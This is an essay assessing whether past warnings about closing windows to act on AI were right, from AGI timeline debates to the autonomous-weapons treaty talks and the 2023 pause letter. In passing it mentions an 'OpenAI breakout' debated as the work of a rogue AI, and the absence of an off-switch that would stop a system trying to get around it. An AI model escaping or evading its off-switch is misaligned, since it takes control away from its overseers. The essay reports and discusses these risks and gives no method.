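Andrew Ng made the best-known claim that there was plenty of time. He had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the field's current work to machines that could wipe people out. He often compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

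He explained the comparison that spring. A computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, and Mars might be crowded by then, but nobody had set foot there yet, so he didn't see how anyone could work productively on the problem. By December he was using Alpha Centauri as the example instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he was using Mars again in March 2016. In 2017 he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that a sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes the version in which he says outright that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". That article is about autonomous weapons, which is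 a separate dispute with its own dates.

Ng was making two claims, that the danger was centuries away and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. The second was soon proved wrong, as useful work began while he was still telling the joke. In 2016 Amodei, who had earlier worked with Ng, and several co-authors published a list of practical safety problems that researchers could study on existing systems. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing people two short clips and asking which looked more like one. The method didn't solve alignment, but AI companies later used it to get chatbots to follow instructions.

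The claim about centuries is still undecided, because no superintelligence has arrived and governments and researchers can still prepare for one, but it looks bad. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng argued that AI was still very limited, and that nearly all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. In late 2026, language models write software, hold long conversations and find ways into computer systems. They are neural networks of the same broad family as the ones Ng was building at Baidu, but far larger and trained on far more data. Their abilities cast doubt on the claim that there was no realistic path from that work to dangerous machines.

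Ng hasn't changed his mind. Constantin reports that in September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. This is a different argument from his Mars comparison, in which he accepted that the problem might be real one day but said to leave it until later. If the chance is that small, there is almost nothing to prepare for, however much time there is.

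### What Etzioni asked, and what he concluded

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed senior AI researchers in March 2016. The main American association of AI researchers sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. The question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 fellows who replied chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

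No superintelligence existed in March 2026, when the first period ended, so all 80 fellows were right not to pick it. People who expected AGI by 2020 were wrong. The next period runs to 2041, and the six fellows who chose it look much less eccentric now than they did then. In June 2026, Amodei forecast a country of geniuses in a datacenter within a year or two, which would put superintelligence near the start of that period, though the other 74 fellows may still turn out to be right.

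But Etzioni, who called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", concluded that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, even though he hadn't asked them about threats. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, were especially annoyed because Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried anyway. They added that Bostrom had asked some of the most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied put at least a 15% chance on human-level AI turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity. They wrote that by Etzioni's reasoning, we should ignore climate change too.

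A larger survey from the same period supports their point better than the climate comparison does. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented at two big machine learning conferences. North American respondents expected human-level AI in 74 years on average, and Asian respondents in 30. Yet 48% of all respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on the risks, and only 12% wanted less.

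Etzioni replied that claims about risk needed data and that his article had supplied some. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

In 2020 Etzioni made the claim about time explicit. He proposed four "canaries", abilities that would appear well before human-level AI and warn of its approach. These were formulating its own learning problems, driving as well as a person, doing a doctor's whole job, and holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Once an AI had one of these abilities, he wrote, "we will have ample time before the emergence of human-level AI" to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do. A critic answered him line by line in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. The critic agreed that these were good signs, and for that reason thought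 it absurd to wait for them. An AI that could do a doctor's whole job would already be close to human level, and preparing might take many years. The critic compared waiting to cutting the budget for disease control until an outbreak had begun.

The conversation canary has collapsed. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer, but any chatbot since about 2023 can, and can continue the conversation. The driving canary is at least showing signs of collapse, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. So his "ample time" started in about 2023, and nobody yet has an off-switch that would reliably stop a system trying to get around it. If Amodei is right about the next year or two, ample time will have meant about five years. Etzioni's claim is undecided,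 but it is the one from this period most likely to be settled soon.

Etzioni now wants some things done without waiting for more canaries. In *Etzioni on AI* (2026), he describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark. They disagreed about whether the OpenAI breakout was caused by a rogue AI or by human error, but agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

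### No alarm to wait for

More than two years before Etzioni proposed his canaries, Yudkowsky had argued that no such warning sign would work. His October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which smoke came into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three students did nothing, even once they were coughing. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Each person was looking at the others to see whether it was an emergency, while trying to look calm.

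A fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire, much worse than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky thought people respond to the alarm because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would let people respond to the risks of AI without that embarrassment, because any earlier sign would be open to argument.

He supported this partly with history. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that when experts say "fifty years", they mean that they can't see how to do it, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He added that they judge the difficulty by their current tools, although any graduate student will soon have better ones.

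His best evidence came from a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, one of them said that AI wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a program must work out what a word like "it" refers to, as in Etzioni's question about the trophy. That forecast was only narrowly correct. GPT-2 scored 71% at about the time the two years ran out, and another program reached about 90% later the same year.

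The researchers in Grace's survey also gave him a good argument. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Others were asked about every occupation instead, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The questions are nearly the same, so it's hard to believe that either answer came from a worked-out forecast.

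Yudkowsky's historical cases are weaker. You can always find an expert who was too pessimistic, and the history of nanotechnology has several who were too optimistic, including Yudkowsky himself. He also admits that people who say AGI is near are usually guessing. He therefore bases his advice to start at once on another argument, which he took from Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, nobody would say there was nothing to do until it got closer. Someone who did want to wait should at least be able to say what needs doing, in what order, and how long before the landing each job has to begin. Neither Ng nor Etzioni did this, though it's a fair thing to ask of them.

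MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted the essay's warning about people who would rather wait: "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case". This is a window claim with no date, so it is undecided. The prediction that there will be no alarm also remains undecided until somebody builds AGI, but events so far allow a partial check. People are now much less embarrassed to voice their fears about AI. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, and the resignation post got 150 million views. Yudkowsky had thought people would feel nervous about saying such things until very near the end, so either he was wrong or the end is near. He also said that agreement would never come, and Ng showed the same month that it still had not.

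Grace (2021), who had led the survey, disputed the comparison itself. She accepted that fear of embarrassment holds people back, but thought that groups often start to act without anything as decisive as an alarm. The embarrassment has faded without any single event ending it, which fits her view better than his.

### The pressure to say "soon"

Jessica Taylor thought social pressure could have the opposite effect. She had worked at the institute and was first author on one of the alignment papers Yudkowsky cited in the essay. In a July 2019 blog post, "The AI Timelines Scam", she argued that people who say AGI is coming soon have an easier time getting money, recruits and attention. If they add that it's dangerous, they also have a reason to keep their work secret, so outsiders can't check whether it is making progress. She compared this to the 1980s, when Japan's Fifth Generation project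 promised a new kind of intelligent computer. Western researchers used the fear of falling behind to raise money, and the promised machines never came.

By "scam" she meant a situation that rewards one answer, so that honest people drift towards it. She didn't mean that these people were all lying, and critics on LessWrong disliked the word for that reason. They also objected that many of the people with short timelines worked at nonprofits with no product to sell, and that businessmen being overexcited about AGI doesn't make it any further away.

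Her argument and Yudkowsky's can both be true, because they describe different people. A professor on a panel who predicts AGI in ten years risks looking like a crank, while a founder who predicts it in fifty won't raise much money. You learn almost nothing from somebody who would say "soon" whatever the facts were, or from a chief scientist who says "not for centuries" while his company sells AI. Knowing these incentives helps you decide whose opinions to discount, but you still have to study the machines themselves to work out when AGI will arrive.

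Taylor gave no deadline and didn't say there was plenty of time, so her post made no claim about the time left that can be checked. Events over the past seven years have gone against anyone who read it as a reason to relax. Readers would have done better to ask people with short timelines for predictions that outsiders could check, and many of those predictions would have come true.

### What OpenAI feared about GPT-2

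People often cite OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 as a false alarm about AI. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any passage in a plausible style. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one. Newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many people now remember the announcement as a claim that GPT-2 might destroy the world.

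OpenAI feared that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse, or produce spam and phishing emails in bulk. It didn't suggest that GPT-2 would do anything on its own. OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right, that other groups had the skills to copy the work, and that it wanted researchers to get used to thinking before they published.

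The time to act really was limited, because a company can't take back a model once strangers have downloaded it. OpenAI used the delay to let outside researchers study misuse, and released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. That August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The chance to keep a model like GPT-2 out of circulation had lasted six months, and OpenAI had been right that others could copy it. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

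OpenAI did what the verdict had urged, so the verdict is answered. OpenAI's fears about this model were probably too great, judging by how little happened after November. But its list was good, and people now use much better models for everything on it.

### Too late for alignment, but not for a treaty

In 2017 the institute started a new line of alignment research, much of it unpublished. In December 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should instead work on dying with a little more dignity.

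He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, a project that doubles the odds earns the same dignity whether they start at 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 10. He meant this to give people a reason to keep doing useful work when no single project seemed likely to save anyone. He also told them not to abandon their ethics for desperate schemes, or pretend that a bad plan would work because they couldn't bear the alternative.

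Given the date, readers asked whether the post was a joke. He answered that of course it was, then called it a preview of what he might have to say later if things really got that desperate. Two months later he published a long list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone, without presenting it as a joke, so it's reasonable to read the April post as sincere.

Whether it was too late to solve alignment depended on how long AGI would take to arrive, so a delay could make it feasible again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving alignment takes 30 years and superintelligence is 10 years away. Work then needed to start at least 20 years ago. If governments agreed to stop AI development for 25 years, superintelligence would be 35 years away, and researchers starting now would have five years to spare.

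The institute later acted on this reasoning. In January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and on talking to the public, while continuing some research. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood much more. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that autumn MIRI (2025) told its followers online that the film director Kathryn Bigelow was reading it.

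The change of strategy implies that the institute's leaders thought time for a technical solution had run out, or would run out before anyone found one, but that there was still time for a political one. Otherwise they would have had little reason to hire people to talk to governments. The change also reversed Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, which called for politicians to stay out of the way.

The claim that it was too late for alignment is still undecided. Nobody has solved alignment, which would show that the claim was premature, and no uncontrollable AI has ended the attempt to solve it. Researchers can still do everything they could do in April 2022, with more money and far more capable models to experiment on, but they may have less time. The institute's newer claim is that governments can still stop AI if they act soon. Barnett makes the same claim in *The Closing Window*, without giving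 a date.

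## 2015 to 2026: the campaign to ban autonomous weapons before they spread

Since 2015, campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued to the same forum in Geneva, year after year, that the chance to ban these weapons is about to disappear. Theirs is the easiest of the early warnings to check because, unlike most people who warned about AGI, they named a meeting where their proposal could be put to a vote.

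An autonomous weapon chooses a target and attacks it without a person making that choice. The governments' expert group, the GGE on LAWS, used much the same definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), which covers any weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone sent to search a valley and destroy any tank it recognises is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that a pilot steers into a tank is not.

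The forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which countries adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or hit soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members restrict a kind of weapon by adding a protocol, in effect a small treaty. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in war, and the campaigners hoped to repeat that success. But the 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

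### Four warnings between 2015 and 2017

The first warning came in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* said that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". The letter, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking, Musk, Russell and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable". Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no rare materials, it predicted that every large army would mass-produce them and that terrorists and dictators would soon buy them on the black market.

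A week later the campaign said explicitly in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* that states could still prevent the weapons, but that "our window of opportunity for doing so is rapidly closing". The article compared the letter with the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued ten years after Hiroshima.

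In August 2017 the heads of nearly 100 robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons. "We do not have long to act," they said, comparing the weapons to a Pandora's box that would be hard to close (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*). They published the letter on the day a new UN expert group had been due to meet for the first time, but the UN had called off the meeting because a few countries hadn't paid their dues.

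The group did meet that November, and during its session Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed a short film in Geneva called "Slaughterbots". Crowder (2017) described it as "hyper-realistic, anxiety-laden, and deeply creepy". In the film, the head of a fictional company demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. Swarms of these drones then murder lawmakers and students. Russell appears at the end to say the film only combines technologies that already exist. He adds, as Common Dreams reported, that "the window to act is closing fast".

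None of these warnings gives a date, though the first comes close. If the weapons were years away, not decades, and a ban had to come before anyone used them, states had until about 2025. In these warnings, the chance for a ban ends when one army fields the weapons, its rivals copy them, and they soon become so cheap and useful that nobody will give them up.

Russell told the BBC in 2021, in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Reith Lectures*, that the Russian ambassador in Geneva had dismissed the film as science fiction and said nobody needed to worry about such weapons for 25 or 30 years. Russell said in the same interview that they were "starting to be manufactured and sold".

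### What armies did in the meantime

The most famous case is from Libya. In March 2021 UN investigators reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating troops a year earlier. They wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But they didn't show that a drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

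The evidence from Ukraine is better, though most of it concerns drones that are only partly autonomous. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so Ukrainian engineers added software that keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres. The pilot has already picked the target, so these drones aren't autonomous weapons under the definition above. But in October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had also carried out attacks on a small scale with no human involved. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, treats the deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine as an established fact.

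It's hard to be more exact, because wreckage doesn't show whether a person approved the attack. The army that launched the drone knows, but it has reasons to exaggerate what its weapons can do or to keep quiet about it. The fairest summary is probably in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which cites activists as saying that armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few instances in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. That summary doesn't establish how often, if ever, the drones have picked targets by themselves.

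The letter's forecast that autonomous weapons would become feasible was roughly right, but its forecast that they would spread is still unproven. Cheap drones have become as common as the Kalashnikov in some wars, but people fly most of them.

### How one word took up a conference

The members of the Convention began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and agreed in December 2016 to set up the expert group. Its first session, in November 2017, ended with a plan for further discussions. The group met again most years, and from 2024 it had the more definite task of writing a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let countries work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

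The work was slow, even for diplomacy. The group met formally for 30 days in three years. The Convention's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a text by consensus. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired it, presented the text a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply, and requires enough human judgment and control to obey them. Austria's delegate welcomed it but complained that a few countries had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

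The next decision was whether to turn the text into a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted on whether to call for negotiations. Løvold gives the result as 163 in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023, but that resolution asked for much less.

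A General Assembly vote can't bind the Convention, where Russia and the United States each have a veto. When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. It then rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). After a night of arguing, the members agreed on the morning of 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. They have until 2028 to do it, and they left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

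The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, but the Swiss news report that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* was much less positive. In a statement published as the conference ended, the Red Cross, which has pressed for binding rules for years, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding deal in 2026, but he leaves office at the end of the year without one.

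Still, the agreement gives the members, for the first time, a shared text, a date, and an instruction to produce some kind of instrument. But Russia can object in 2028 to anything it could object to in 2026, so the date puts little pressure on it.

### Those who thought a ban unnecessary or unworkable

Russia says the laws of war already cover these weapons. Its delegate told the September meeting that there were no convincing arguments for extra restrictions in advance, that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce war's harm to civilians. Russia obviously wants to be free to build them, but people outside government have also argued that they could spare civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and that it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would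 shoot, because it doesn't need to protect itself.

The campaign answered in *Scientific American* that an algorithm can't judge whether an attack is proportionate, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, and that nobody can be held responsible when it gets this wrong. If the first point were meant to hold for all time, it would seem weaker to me than the second, because the software of 2015 is a poor guide to what software can judge now.

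Others thought a ban might be desirable but wouldn't work. In 2013 the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that autonomy would arrive through small improvements to legal weapons, with no obvious place to draw a line. The war in Ukraine has largely borne them out. A software update could turn a drone that finishes an attack its pilot began into one that begins the attack itself, and an inspector would see no difference between the two machines. A blinding laser is easier to ban because it is a separate device that an army has to buy.

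Two years later, the journalist Evan Ackerman responded to the open letter with an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, arguing that no ban could stop people from building such weapons because the parts were already sold as toys. That is true of terrorists, but it matters less for armies. Chemists have known how to make mustard gas for more than a century, but most armies don't stock it, partly because their governments promised not to and partly because using it would disgrace them.

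The sceptics' best evidence comes from the drone war. Faced with jamming, an army fighting for its country's survival found that its drones worked better with less human control, and it's doubtful that a protocol signed in 2016 would have restrained it for long.

### The option that went and the ones that remain

Whether the warnings of 2015 and 2017 were right depends on what "act" meant. If it meant banning autonomous weapons before anyone used them, they were right. Even without the Libyan case, if Saker's account is true, the chance to do that had gone by about 2023, within the time the open letter implied. States could ban blinding lasers without asking any army to give up a weapon it was using, but that is no longer possible for autonomous weapons.

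There are two reasons to be careful with this verdict. First, Israel has since the 1990s sold the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them without further orders. Under a broad definition of autonomous weapons, the chance to ban them before first use had gone before the letter was written, although the campaigners mostly feared weapons that hunt people. Second, a ban may never have been likely. In late 2017 only 22 countries wanted an outright ban, and the main military powers, any of which could have blocked it, were not keen.

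If "act" meant writing any binding rules, the claim was premature. Nine years after the company heads said they didn't have long, governments can still agree on a treaty, and they have set aside two years to work on something that might become one. Stop Killer Robots itself wrote in August 2026 that "states still have time to act".

The campaigners overstated how firmly the spread of autonomous weapons would end the chance of a ban, because states do sometimes give up weapons they have used. After the First World War they banned the use of poison gas, and in 1997 more than a hundred countries signed a treaty against anti-personnel mines, which armies had been laying for decades. They negotiated it outside the Convention because consensus there had produced only weak limits. But bans on weapons already in use tend to be weakest where people expect to fight. The United States, Russia and China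 never joined the mine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian invasion.

Something similar could happen with autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of members (at least 65) can call a negotiating conference that no single country can veto. About 100 members wanted binding rules in November, so there may be enough votes. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that some observers and former military officials also want states to consider a process outside the UN framework. Either route could produce a treaty fairly quickly, but probably without the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

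Campaigners kept warning that time was running out after the weapons appeared. A 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast opened by saying that the age of lethal autonomous weapons "is here", and then that the window to draw a line was "rapidly closing". *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported an August 2026 warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". These warnings aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the aim in 2015 was to stop the weapons from being used, and now it is to restrict them before every army depends on them. But someone who had heard only the slogans would not know that the chance to prevent their use had already gone, and might reasonably conclude that the campaigners had been raising false alarms.

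The effect of the delay is harder to judge. Companies now sell these weapons and soldiers rely on related ones, so a treaty will face objections from people with something to lose. The United States has moved from supporting a mild resolution to opposing negotiations. The agreed text also has no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, though the campaign considers such a ban essential and the Red Cross has recommended one since 2021. Some of this would have happened without the delay, since the governments that weakened the text in 2026 were no keener on a strict treaty in 2016.

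Waiting also brought some benefits. Diplomats in 2015 would have had to define weapons that hardly existed, an example of the Collingridge dilemma. They now have a description that even Russia accepted. Support has grown too, from 22 countries in 2017 to the 130 that Stop Killer Robots counts today. Part of the growth came from asking for less. The 22 wanted an outright ban, while the 130 want a binding treaty, which could permit most autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

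A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is therefore the most valuable option still open. Governments could lose that option by 2028 even if they sign a treaty, because a protocol that regulates these weapons would also make them legal, and armies would then buy them without qualms.

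## 2023: the pause letter and the first AI safety summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published another open letter asking AI companies to pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Many people now remember the words "6 months" in the letter as a prediction of when disaster would come.

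### What the six months were for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI company and laboratory to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, starting at once and lasting "at least 6 months". The letter gave no date for a disaster.

The institute wanted companies to spend the pause writing shared safety rules with outside experts. Independent auditors would check that systems built under those rules were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Every important developer had to take part, and outsiders had to be able to verify that they did. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, governments were supposed to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling the models they had, and research on smaller ones could continue. In a World Economic Forum video, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell complained that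 some people thought the letter banned AI research.

In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute admitted that the regulators, audits and other measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped a pause would at least help build the political will for them. It also said that rivals couldn't catch up in six months. These two answers don't fit together very well, because a pause long enough to put the measures in place might also have been long enough for a rival to catch up.

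The letter makes one claim about time. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. The institute quoted this and replied, "That point is now." Its reason was that companies were racing to build systems that even their makers couldn't understand or reliably control. It didn't say how long the race could go on before stopping became impossible.

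### A worldwide shutdown and a single sentence

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* a week later, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down the large clusters of chips and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like the conditions at the time.

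He gave no year for this either. He wrote that making such an AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He came closest to a date when he described parents in the field who see a daughter lose her first tooth and think she won't get the chance to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, and a six-year-old in 2023 would turn 18 in about 2035, so if this was a forecast, it was for some time before then. It is too early to judge the article's claim about how much time is left.

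The third famous warning of that spring was a 22-word statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in total.

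The statement contains no specific request and no deadline, so it isn't a claim that time was running out. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the centre, said in the press release that it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place, which people who believe time has almost run out don't usually need to argue. In Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, he said the warning wasn't about GPT-4 or the ChatGPT of the day, and compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who warned people before anyone had built a bomb.

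None of these three warnings has a date that has passed. The pause letter did not predict a catastrophe by September 2023, so the world's survival past that month does not prove it wrong. It is fair to object that all three warnings are hard to prove wrong because they give no date.

### The objection that the danger was imaginary

Many critics at the time had a different complaint. The first footnote of the pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors replied within days that the letter exaggerated what such models could do. They were worried about what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's writing and art as training data, and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They argued that talk of powerful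 digital minds drew attention away from the companies responsible.

The institute answered in its FAQ that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for European rules on AI that covered ordinary harms. On the charge of hype, it admitted it might be wrong about AGI, but said people could misuse existing systems anyway. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a program for designing medicines could design new chemical weapons instead.

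The critics were wrong about where the technology was going. Whether AI was "human-competitive at general tasks" was debatable in 2023, when models invented references and got sums wrong, but it no longer is, because AI agents now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

They had a better point about present harms, which were real and which governments had neglected, but it doesn't follow that fear of extinction caused the neglect. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction didn't make people less worried about bias or misinformation. People still cared more about those immediate harms than about extinction. This is decent evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, because time a committee spends on superintelligence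 reduces the time it has for other issues.

### How an interview became a two-year deadline

In June 2023, Matt Clifford, who was helping the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set up a task force on AI, gave an interview to TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) quoted him as saying that cyberattacks and biological weapons could "kill many humans – not all humans" given where he expected models to be in two years' time. He thought AI might surpass human intelligence within two years, but only on a very bullish view. Newspapers reported a deadline, but although he wanted global regulation, he didn't say when it would be too late for it.

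The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) reported that Clifford had "put a tight timeframe on the opportunity remaining for policymakers". Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* went further, writing that society may have "just two years to save the world". It also reported that he put the chance of AI wiping people out at "zero", when he had said "not zero". According to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*, Clifford then said that the headlines didn't reflect his views.

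The newspapers' deadline of June 2025 was premature, since governments could still regulate AI after that date. Clifford's own forecast was fairly accurate. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Nobody had used AI to kill large numbers of people in this way, but Clifford had been talking about what models would make possible.

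### People who did say it was nearly too late

Some people warned that the chance to act was closing. Two days after the pause letter, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two campaigners against harmful technology published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* in the *New York Times* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They argued that people should deal with AI before politics, the economy and daily life came to depend on it, and warned that once chaos had broken out, it would be "too late to remedy it" (quoted in Stuff, *Hold your AI horses, experts warn*, 2023).

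This warning is about the hardening that Winner described. It has no deadline, and it is not yet clear whether it was right, but dependence on AI has certainly grown. More than a billion people now use AI, and companies have built much of their software with it.

In September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". This is about as close as any senior official came that year to announcing a last chance. She said AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected. Her main requests were quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, a global scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change, and minimum global standards.

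The first two requests have been met. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Nobody has agreed on global standards, but she set no deadline for them, so the outcome of that request is undecided.

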